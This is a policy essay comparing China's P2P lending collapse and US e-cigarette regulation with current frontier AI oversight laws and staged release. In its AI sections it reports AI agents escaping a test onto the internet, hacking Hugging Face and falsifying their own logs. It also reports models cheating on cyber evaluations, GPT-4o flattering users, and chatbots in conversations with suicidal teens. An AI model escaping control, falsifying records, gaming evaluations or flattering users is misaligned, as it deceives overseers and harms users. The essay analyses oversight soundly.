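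The business also changed while officials left it alone. *P2P lending in China*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how platforms at first only matched lenders with borrowers, but from about 2012 pooled investors' money and often guaranteed repayment. That is acting as a bank, but most platforms had registered as consultancies, and in mid-2014 their registered capital averaged only about $3.8 million. Many could keep their promises only by paying earlier investors with money from later ones.

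Ezubao was the best-known fraud. By December 2015 it had handled about 75 billion yuan (some $11.5 billion) for 909,500 investors, and 95% of the projects it advertised were fake. Tens of thousands of investors protested, and some travelled to Beijing to demonstrate outside government offices.

Officials had compared the industry's size with that of the banks, so they could judge whether a collapse would threaten the financial system. They had not required platforms to prove that their borrowers existed, or to disclose where they kept investors' money, how much they had guaranteed or how they would repay people if they closed. Since platforms needed no financial licence, no regulator had a complete list of them. Private figures were incomplete too, with Wangdai Zhijia counting 272,000 investors in failed platforms by the end of 2015, less than a third of the number in Ezubao alone.

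### The rules and the collapse

In its Interim Measures of 2016, the government ordered platforms to go back to matching lenders with borrowers. Platforms had to keep investors' money at a commercial bank and publish information about themselves and their borrowers. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) from a single platform and one million yuan in total.

Well-run platforms could meet those requirements, but they also had to register with local authorities, and officials kept changing the terms. The first deadline was June 2018, and in August officials moved it to December. In April 2019 the media published a third scheme with much higher capital requirements, but the government never officially issued it. Four provinces announced that none of their platforms had passed. Caixin Global's *Fintech Focus* (2018) reports that some other firms had left peer-to-peer lending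 for short-term "cash loans", in extreme cases at more than 1,000% interest a year, and regulators had to write new rules for those.

Fewer platforms failed in 2018 than in 2016, but those that failed had about 1,200 investors each on average, up from about 100. The new rules put pressure on the platforms, investors grew worried and withdrew their money, and the withdrawals caused more platforms to fail. The city of Hangzhou turned two sports stadiums into complaint centres. Lufax, the largest platform, announced in July 2019 that it was leaving the business.

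In November 2020 China's banking regulator announced that no platforms were left. Its chairman, Guo Shuqing, had said that August that the platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan, about $115 billion. Wangdai Zhijia had counted only 667 billion yuan of outstanding loans in mid-2019, so either the portal had missed a lot of lending or its total left out platforms that had already failed. The government had been right that it could close the industry, but doing so did not bring back money that the platforms had already lent or spent.

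### How American regulators lost five years on e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. When they began arriving in the United States, the FDA stopped shipments at the border as unapproved drug devices. Two distributors, Smoking Everywhere and NJOY, challenged this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and won in January 2010 (*Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*).

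An appeals court agreed that December, in an opinion by Williams (2010). The lawyer Carvajal (2010) explained in *Yes, e-cigarettes are Tobacco Products (Not Drugs/Devices)* that the FDA could not treat e-cigarettes as drugs unless the seller claimed they had a drug's effects, such as helping people quit smoking. Sellers could therefore avoid the drug rules by saying nothing about quitting, which gave them a reason not to study whether their products helped smokers.

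After the ruling, the FDA could still regulate e-cigarettes under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which requires a company to show that a new tobacco product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" before selling it. But the Act at first covered only cigarettes and three other kinds of product, and the FDA had to issue a rule to add more. It issued the rule adding e-cigarettes in May 2016, more than five years after the court's decision.

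By then about 25,000 products were newly subject to the Act, and all of them became illegal as soon as the rule took effect. The FDA therefore promised to delay enforcement. Most e-cigarette makers would have until August 2018 to apply and could then keep selling for another year while the agency reviewed the application. In May 2017 the FDA extended the deadline by three months. In August 2017 it moved the deadline to 2022 and dropped the limit on how long a product could stay on sale during review. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's decision in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019).

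Federal health agencies survey students about tobacco every year, and the results can be set beside those decisions.

| Year | What happened | High school students who had vaped in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | No federal rules for e-cigarettes | 1.5% |
| 2014 | FDA proposes to cover them | 13.4% |
| 2015 | Juul goes on sale | 16.0% |
| 2016 | FDA issues its rule | 11.3% |
| 2017 | FDA postpones applications to 2022 | 11.7% |
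| 2018 | FDA calls teenage vaping an epidemic | 20.8% |
| 2019 | Court orders an earlier deadline | 27.5% |
| 2020 | Applications fall due | 19.6% |
| 2025 | Thousands of illegal products on sale | 7.1% |

Juul looked like a USB stick, delivered a lot of nicotine smoothly and came in flavours such as mango. Its sales rose from 2.2 million devices in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017. Juul had gone on sale before August 2016, so it qualified for the postponed deadline.

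The postponement looks worse now than it would have in August 2017. The latest survey at the time showed teenage vaping falling by almost a third in a year, and the FDA wanted smokers to have an alternative to cigarettes. The 2018 results came out more than a year after the postponement. A yearly survey is too slow for a product whose sales can grow sevenfold between surveys, and the FDA could also have asked companies for monthly sales figures. It had not committed to bringing the deadline forward if teenage use rose.

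Keeping to the 2016 timetable would not have prevented the surge, since it let Juul sell until August 2018 without applying for permission, and high school use had nearly doubled by then. The gap between 2010 and 2016 did more damage. If the FDA had extended the Act to e-cigarettes in 2012, Juul would have needed permission before its first sale.

### The court's deadline and what followed

Medical and health groups sued over the postponement. In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled that the FDA had broken the law by making the change without asking for public comment. The plaintiffs wanted companies to apply within four months. The FDA said this could clear e-cigarettes from shops and send former smokers back to cigarettes, and proposed ten months, which the judge accepted. In his July order, he found "purposeful avoidance" by the industry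 and a "shockingly low rate of filings". Small makers had argued, with some justification, that there were too few laboratories to test their products, but the larger companies could have paid for applications years before. Grimm (2020) later moved the deadline to 9 September 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic.

The FDA then received more than 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, against just over a thousand in the previous two years. GAO's *Tobacco Products*, published in September 2026, found that almost 132,000 were still pending at the end of 2025 and that reviews had taken 507 days on average, although the court had allowed one year.

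Teenage vaping has fallen a long way since 2019. In 2025, 5.2% of middle and high school students, or 1.44 million, had vaped in the past month (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026, *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*). Only 36% of the schools approached took part, which makes the figure less certain. The FDA's review system probably explains little of the decline, because 64% of these students used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand that the agency has not authorised. Likelier causes include the rise in the federal smoking age to 21, the pandemic and the 2019 outbreak of lung injuries from vaping.

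The illegal e-cigarette market is much larger than the legal one. GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) reports more than 6,000 e-cigarette products on sale, of which the FDA had authorised 39. In *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, former senator Burr (2026) gives an estimate that 86% of e-cigarettes in the US are illicit. Burr may be sympathetic to the industry, since he represented North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, but GAO's count also shows that most products on sale are unauthorised.

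Companies and campaigners disagree about the cause. Altria (2026), a tobacco company, argues in a lawsuit that the FDA's paperwork held back lawful products while Chinese makers sold whatever they liked. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco…*, blames the FDA for not enforcing the law against every unauthorised product. Both can be right. An unenforced ban mainly hurts the companies that obey it, and a company that expects to wait years for an answer has less reason to obey.

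### Why late restrictions are hard

Chinese lending platforms and vape shops were the kind of small, cheap units that Collingridge preferred, but they still became entrenched. Several things can cause this, and they can arise with other technologies too.

Users can come to depend on a product through addiction or for practical reasons. In 2025 more than a quarter of the students who vaped did so every day, and a ban does not remove their craving, so some will buy from illegal sellers. Peer-to-peer loans in China lasted about eight months on average in 2016, so a small firm with a longer project had to borrow again, and lost its funding if the lenders left.

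In December 2018, three months after the head of the FDA had called teenage vaping an epidemic, Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul. A company that has spent that much will fight for the product, and its shareholders will expect it to. Investors in China's lending platforms included state-owned enterprises, according to McKinsey's *What today's shake-out in China's peer-to-peer lending market means for fintech*. Their involvement may have led savers to think the platforms were safe, and it gave parts of the state a financial interest in an industry the state had to police.

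**Organised opposition.** An established industry may have many trade associations to oppose new rules, while a young one seldom has any. Eighteen companies and groups signed the industry's brief in the 2019 case, and that November vapers and shop owners protested outside the White House against a proposed ban on flavours. The policy that followed in January 2020 restricted flavoured cartridges but largely spared disposable devices, which teenagers then took up. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusal of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, ruling that the agency had unlawfully imposed a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). Users do not always side with the companies, though, and in China investors' protests to get their money back pushed the government to act faster.

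When nobody needs a licence, new firms can appear faster than a regulator can hire inspectors, so a simple register is much easier to require at the start than to build later. China shared the work between a national regulator and provincial governments and still had not registered the peer-to-peer lending industry three years after the 2016 rules. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) counted 88 actions by the US Justice Department over e-cigarettes from 2022 to 2025. Fifty of these only added a seller to a list of firms breaking the law, and federal prosecutors' offices filed 24 cases. Two joint operations seized more than five million devices, but Altria points out that only American factories have to register with the FDA, so the agency does not know who the foreign suppliers are. FDA (2026) proposed a rule in June to make illegal foreign products easier to identify.

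Shutting down a technology can itself harm the people who use it. Investors on a lending platform can be worse off once it closes, because nobody is left to collect the loans and borrowers have less reason to repay. Former smokers who lose their e-cigarettes may return to cigarettes, which are more dangerous. Companies can raise such harms in bad faith, but the harms are often real, and they grow with the number of users, so a regulator who has waited can have a good reason to wait longer.

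Regulators can reduce this last problem by planning for it early. Britain's FCA requires lending platforms to arrange for another firm to take over their loans if they fail. Since 2019, it has also required them to keep a manual explaining how to wind the business down. Ezubao's investors had no comparable plan to protect them.

### Would earlier rules have kept the benefits?

Both industries did some good. Only 14% of small Chinese firms had a bank loan or credit line, and between 20% and 40% of peer-to-peer lending went to small and medium-sized firms. The platforms had 8.8 million borrowers in 2016, though some of those listed by fraudulent platforms did not exist.

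The United States offers a rough test of whether China could have kept honest lending while stopping fraud. In 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required platforms to register what they sold to investors as securities. The expense left only two large platforms selling to the general public, Prosper and LendingClub, and institutions came to supply about two thirds of their money. But American peer-to-peer lending still rose from $3.2 billion in 2013 to $27.4 billion in 2018. In some states, according to *How Disruptive is Financial Technology?* (2026), platforms also had to convince regulators that they screened out fraudulent borrowers before they could raise money from the public, which Ezubao could hardly have done.

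The FCA's first rules, in 2014, made platforms keep clients' money separate from their own. British lending nearly tripled over the next four years, from $2.1 billion to $6.4 billion. In 2017 lending was about $90 per person, compared with about $235 in China. Some of that gap reflects fraud and unsustainable promises, and some a greater need for credit in China, where banks served small firms worse. Chinese platforms had also offered guarantees because savers wanted them, so honest platforms would have lost some customers under an early ban on guarantees. Still, requiring separate accounts and checks on borrowers would probably have preserved most of the useful lending, though it would have grown more slowly. Ding and colleagues think the Chinese government originally planned in 2016 to keep the stronger platforms, but by then investors had lost confidence in all of them.

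E-cigarettes are a harder case. The FDA told the court in 2019 that it lacked the data to say whether they helped people quit. Randomised trials have since found that they help more smokers quit than nicotine patches or gum, and Burr cites a medical journal article urging doctors to discuss authorised products with smokers who want an alternative. His claim that vaping is at least 95% less harmful than smoking is less certain, because the figure comes from expert judgement and nobody has yet followed vapers for a lifetime. But almost half a million Americans die from smoking each year, and R Street Institute's *The Public Health Cost of FDA's Tobacco Review Delays* (2026) is right that delay leads to more deaths if it keeps people smoking.

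The benefit of flavoured vapes is hard to separate from the harm. Among students who vape, 62% use fruit flavours. In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured vapes, made by Glas, after months of industry appeals to President Trump, according to ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026). *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely, but the fruit flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA accepted them anyway because users have to unlock each device, which it thought would keep teenagers away.

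If the FDA had won in 2010 and treated e-cigarettes as drugs, companies would have had to run expensive trials before selling them, and smokers might have waited many years for them. Requiring approval under the Tobacco Control Act from 2012 would have stopped Juul's launch, and the FDA would have received far fewer applications than it did in 2020. But judging by the agency's later pace, smokers would have waited under that rule too.

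The European Union took a middle course in 2016. It let companies sell e-cigarettes after giving six months' notice but limited nicotine to 20 milligrams per millilitre, about a third of the strength of Juul's standard American pods. Adults kept a wide choice of products. A similar American limit in 2012 would probably have made Juul less addictive to teenagers without taking e-cigarettes away from smokers, although heavy smokers might have found the weaker products less satisfying. It would not have solved the problem of teenage vaping permanently. British teenagers took up cheap disposable vapes after 2021 despite the European limit, and Britain banned disposables in June 2025.

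## How AI is overseen now: disclosure and incident reports before technical rules

Lawmakers dealing with frontier AI have mostly started by requiring information from developers, whereas Chinese officials let online lenders grow without collecting basic information about them. The main American laws make developers publish their safety plans and report serious failures, but they set no standard that a model has to meet before release. Supporters expect later rules to draw on what the state learns.

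### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

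California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Any of these developers whose revenue, combined with that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Revenue is a convenient but odd measure, since a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train an equally dangerous model.

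Every covered developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

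SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models, which most product laws don't cover. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are not made public.

The state can fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own framework. This gives some legal force to the if-then commitments companies had made voluntarily. But the company still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore takes on more legal risk the more it promises.

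### Which failures count

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", of which the law names four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

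A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests.

Companies must report the first three kinds of incident only if harm has already happened. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model and nobody was injured, the company would not have to tell California under this law. A near miss is reportable only if it involves deception by the model, and even then the developer first judges how much the risk has risen.

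### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

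But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a violation, but not necessarily those who report something dangerous that no law forbids. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility, one of which removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging in 2023, and if a similar number knew about an incident at an AI company, many of them would not be risk staff.

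According to the same analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek a fine. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones are legally required to report incidents but face no fine under the Act if they don't.

### What the first year produced

California has not yet published any incident figures. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a guide to implementing the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, since models have found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, but that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information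 on serious incidents.

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that a state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company let in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

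The official's reading is understandable because nobody was hurt, but the fourth kind of incident comes closer to applying. The agents falsified parts of their own activity logs during a test that measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. Whether this showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion, and a company has little incentive to conclude that it did.

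The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition that failed, that of a critical safety incident. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law was hard to keep up to date, and argued that a federal version should let agencies set standards themselves.

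The rules have been revised through politics instead, and faster than they were for e-cigarettes. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked for amendments to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed bills to certify organisations that can check AI models independently and to register AI auditors. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, then asked officials to study a wider definition of reportable incidents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and independent auditors working inside the laboratories. The resulting recommendations came out two months later.

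SB 53's reporting system deserves little credit for these changes, because the cyberattack that persuaded politicians was not one the system had required anyone to report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks. IRMI lists four items for an incident report under the Act, the same four as in SB 53: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

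New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only if the definition of an incident covers the right events. New York's new office to run the law may be a more promising difference. According to Davis Polk, it will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and is probably used to dealing with companies that know more than it does.

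Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws and argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### Europe's mixed position

The European Union wrote its rules first and then delayed many of them. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The most powerful models are presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

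A voluntary code of practice from 2025 fills in the details, with reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, whether or not anyone was injured. The code would therefore cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face more naturally than California's SB 53, whose weakness is its definition of an incident. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an attack by an unreleased model could fall outside the reporting duty.

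The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, go much further than disclosure, requiring risk management, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes how the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before technical standards were ready. American space companies make the same argument about passenger safety rules. Unlike Congress's bar on those rules, the European delay ends with detailed requirements taking effect unless legislators step in again.

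The delay also limits what Europe can learn in the meantime. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities, and Buscemi and colleagues count both duties among the Act's sources of regulatory learning. Neither duty is in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are. Until those rules apply, few companies can be said to owe a report. Europe will probably begin enforcing its high-risk requirements without incident data that could have shown which requirements matter most.

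### The White House Accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them.

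In early December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and announced deadlines. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Board reviews also have a January date, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The auditors are due, awkwardly, a month before the standards they would presumably check against. The companies also hire the auditors, and an auditor who hopes to keep a client faces a milder version of the conflict in M-Pesa's security test. Still, auditors who work inside a company can see failures that never reach the public, and no other American arrangement now guarantees such access. Their value to oversight depends largely on whether they may tell the government what they find. According to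 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

### Attempts to override the states

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the administration also told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

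The effort has not stopped the states. New York and Illinois have completed their laws, and California wants to extend its own. Companies have a fair complaint that they must follow several reporting systems with different deadlines. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, and New York's law has a similar provision. But replacing the state laws with the Accord alone would leave no American authority with a legal right to the incident reports.

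### The dispute over collecting evidence first

SB 53 grew out of an argument about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and that this understanding was still poor. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. In the meantime, governments should, in their view, require more transparency from developers and monitor harm after release. The group also wanted policymakers to agree in advance which evidence would justify which response.

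Bommasani was later a lead author of the Newsom-commissioned report that shaped SB 53. His group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents (CalMatters, 2025), which is a strong argument for requiring such reports.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is essential, but warn that demanding strong evidence before any action will lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before leave more evidence than new or diffuse ones. Companies also control much of the evidence and choose what to release. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s delayed regulation partly by calling for more research. Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence,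 and they list 15 measures for doing so, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

Both papers favour compulsory disclosure. They differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is missing. Bommasani's side worries that rules based on a poor understanding could burden developers and miss the real danger. Casper and his co-authors think that a lack of evidence about a risk may only mean that nobody with access has looked for it.

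The Hugging Face attack supports parts of both positions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But under the law's definition of incidents, most risks are demonstrated only after someone has died or been injured, which seems like a lot of harm to accept in exchange for evidence. Casper and his co-authors were right to worry that a regime can be called evidence-based and still collect too little evidence. Still, the attack was the kind of concrete event that Bommasani's group wanted policy to respond to, and legislators now know more about which safeguards fail than they did when they debated SB 1047.

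Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Both claims are hard to test. An annual audit might have missed a test that went wrong over a few weeks, but a duty to report the escape would have helped officials even then. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the bill, say they do not regret doing so, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

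### What is missing from each regime

AI developers in the United States don't need permission to release a model, so regulators have no provisional permission to withdraw. The other parts of observe-then-regulate are patchy.

| | Limit on exposure | Trigger | Deadline for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | Thresholds that the developer sets for itself | None, only yearly advice to legislators |
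| New York, RAISE Act | None | Thresholds that the developer sets for itself | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | None in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Training above 10²⁵ operations brings extra duties | Duties already in force |
| EU, high-risk uses | None outside the sandboxes | A serious incident must be reported | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House Accord | None | None known | None for binding rules |

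SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state how many people use a model or how much work it does, so the yearly summaries will have the same gap as NHTSA's crash reports, which lack mileage.

Only Europe has set a date for detailed requirements to begin, and it has already moved that date once. The American laws set no such date, so reporting under them can continue indefinitely, just as crash reporting for driverless cars has continued under a federal order since 2021.

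California's new recommendations would fill two gaps in its oversight. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and have the power to order a model shut down in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would limit what a developer may do inside its own laboratory, which no regime in the table does now. But the legislature would have to pass these measures, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor.

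## Would staged oversight catch AI safety failures early?

Under a reporting law such as California's SB 53, an AI failure can be reported only after somebody notices it, so how early the law catches a failure depends on how easy it is to see. Thousands of people see some failures within a day, while others are in records that nobody reads for months.

People who favour releasing AI in stages argue that real use reveals problems that tests miss. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum essay, points out that test designers choose the situations a model faces, while the public exposes it to an unlimited range of them, including deliberate attacks. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study on cyber defence, also treats artificial tests as a poor guide to real work.

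Testing has become harder too. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The argument for learning from real use is strong when users can see the failure, and much weaker when they can't.

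| Kind of failure | Who could notice it | Example | Time until it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible | Any user | Flattery by GPT-4o | Two days |
| Scattered across private conversations | Families and the company | Companion chatbots and minors | Two years |
| Rare and severe | Testers, if they look first | AI that breaks into company networks | Three months after the model's release |
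| Hidden | Whoever searches the logs | A break-in by a Claude model under test | Seven months |
| Between AI systems | Whoever studies them together | Cheating that could spread from one agent to another | Not known |
| Inside the laboratory | The developer and any outsiders it lets in | AI that speeds up AI research | Nearly four months |

### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. Users posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded someone's decision to stop taking medication. The update had reached everyone by Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

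ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users, so a great many people were exposed, but OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because it still had the old version and ran the whole service itself.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why its checks had failed. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. None of its standard release tests measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to prefer the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and released it.

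The trial was a small staged release, and OpenAI counted the failure as a success because it was measuring whether people were pleased. Adding more users or more weeks with the same measure would not have helped. The flattery became obvious once strangers could compare screenshots. Deployment exposed a problem the tests had missed, but a test for flattery would have found it too, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add one.

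### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. His mother sued in October 2024, about two years after the launch, and the case drew national attention. Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, more than three years after the launch.

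Italy's data protection authority was much quicker. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data, partly because the app did not check users' ages. The authority acted after reading press reports and trying the app, without waiting for a death.

Large companies can have the same delay. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents afterwards found months of conversations about suicide with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in August, and OpenAI, which denies responsibility, introduced parental controls at the end of September. The public learned of the conversations, in which ChatGPT may have done far more harm than it did by flattering users, more than four months after his death. When an update made ChatGPT too agreeable two weeks after he died, people noticed within two days.

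Such harm takes time to detect because the conversations are private and a suicide usually has several causes. Counting deaths in a trial would not have settled whether the chatbot was harmful. Roughly 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so about one death would be expected in a year-long trial with 10,000 teenagers even if the chatbot were harmless. Doubling the risk would add about one more, which could easily be due to chance.

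The warning signs are far more common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This does not show that chatbots cause distress, since unhappy people may seek them out. But a regulator could have asked every company for this figure from the start, along with a sample of its chatbot's replies.

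SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They do not have to report how many users they have, so if referrals double, the state will not know whether the product gained users, its users became more distressed, or the company got better at spotting distressed users.

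A staged release that started with adults could have prevented some of this harm. Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, and it could have tried to keep them out in 2022, although age checks are easy to get around. A staged release that admitted children and waited for complaints would have prevented little more harm than an unstaged one.

### Cyberattacks and the speed of capability

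By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million uses without a failure to show that the failure is rarer than one in a million. A popular chatbot handles that many requests within minutes, so AI companies have plenty of data on accidental failures. A clean record is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. A year without an AI-run attack on a power company may mean that AI cannot carry one out, or that nobody competent has tried yet, which can change at any time.

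AISI therefore tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* gives the attack's length as 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it soon afterwards. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The later version had the same name, so a regulator who tested each model only at launch would have missed the improvement.

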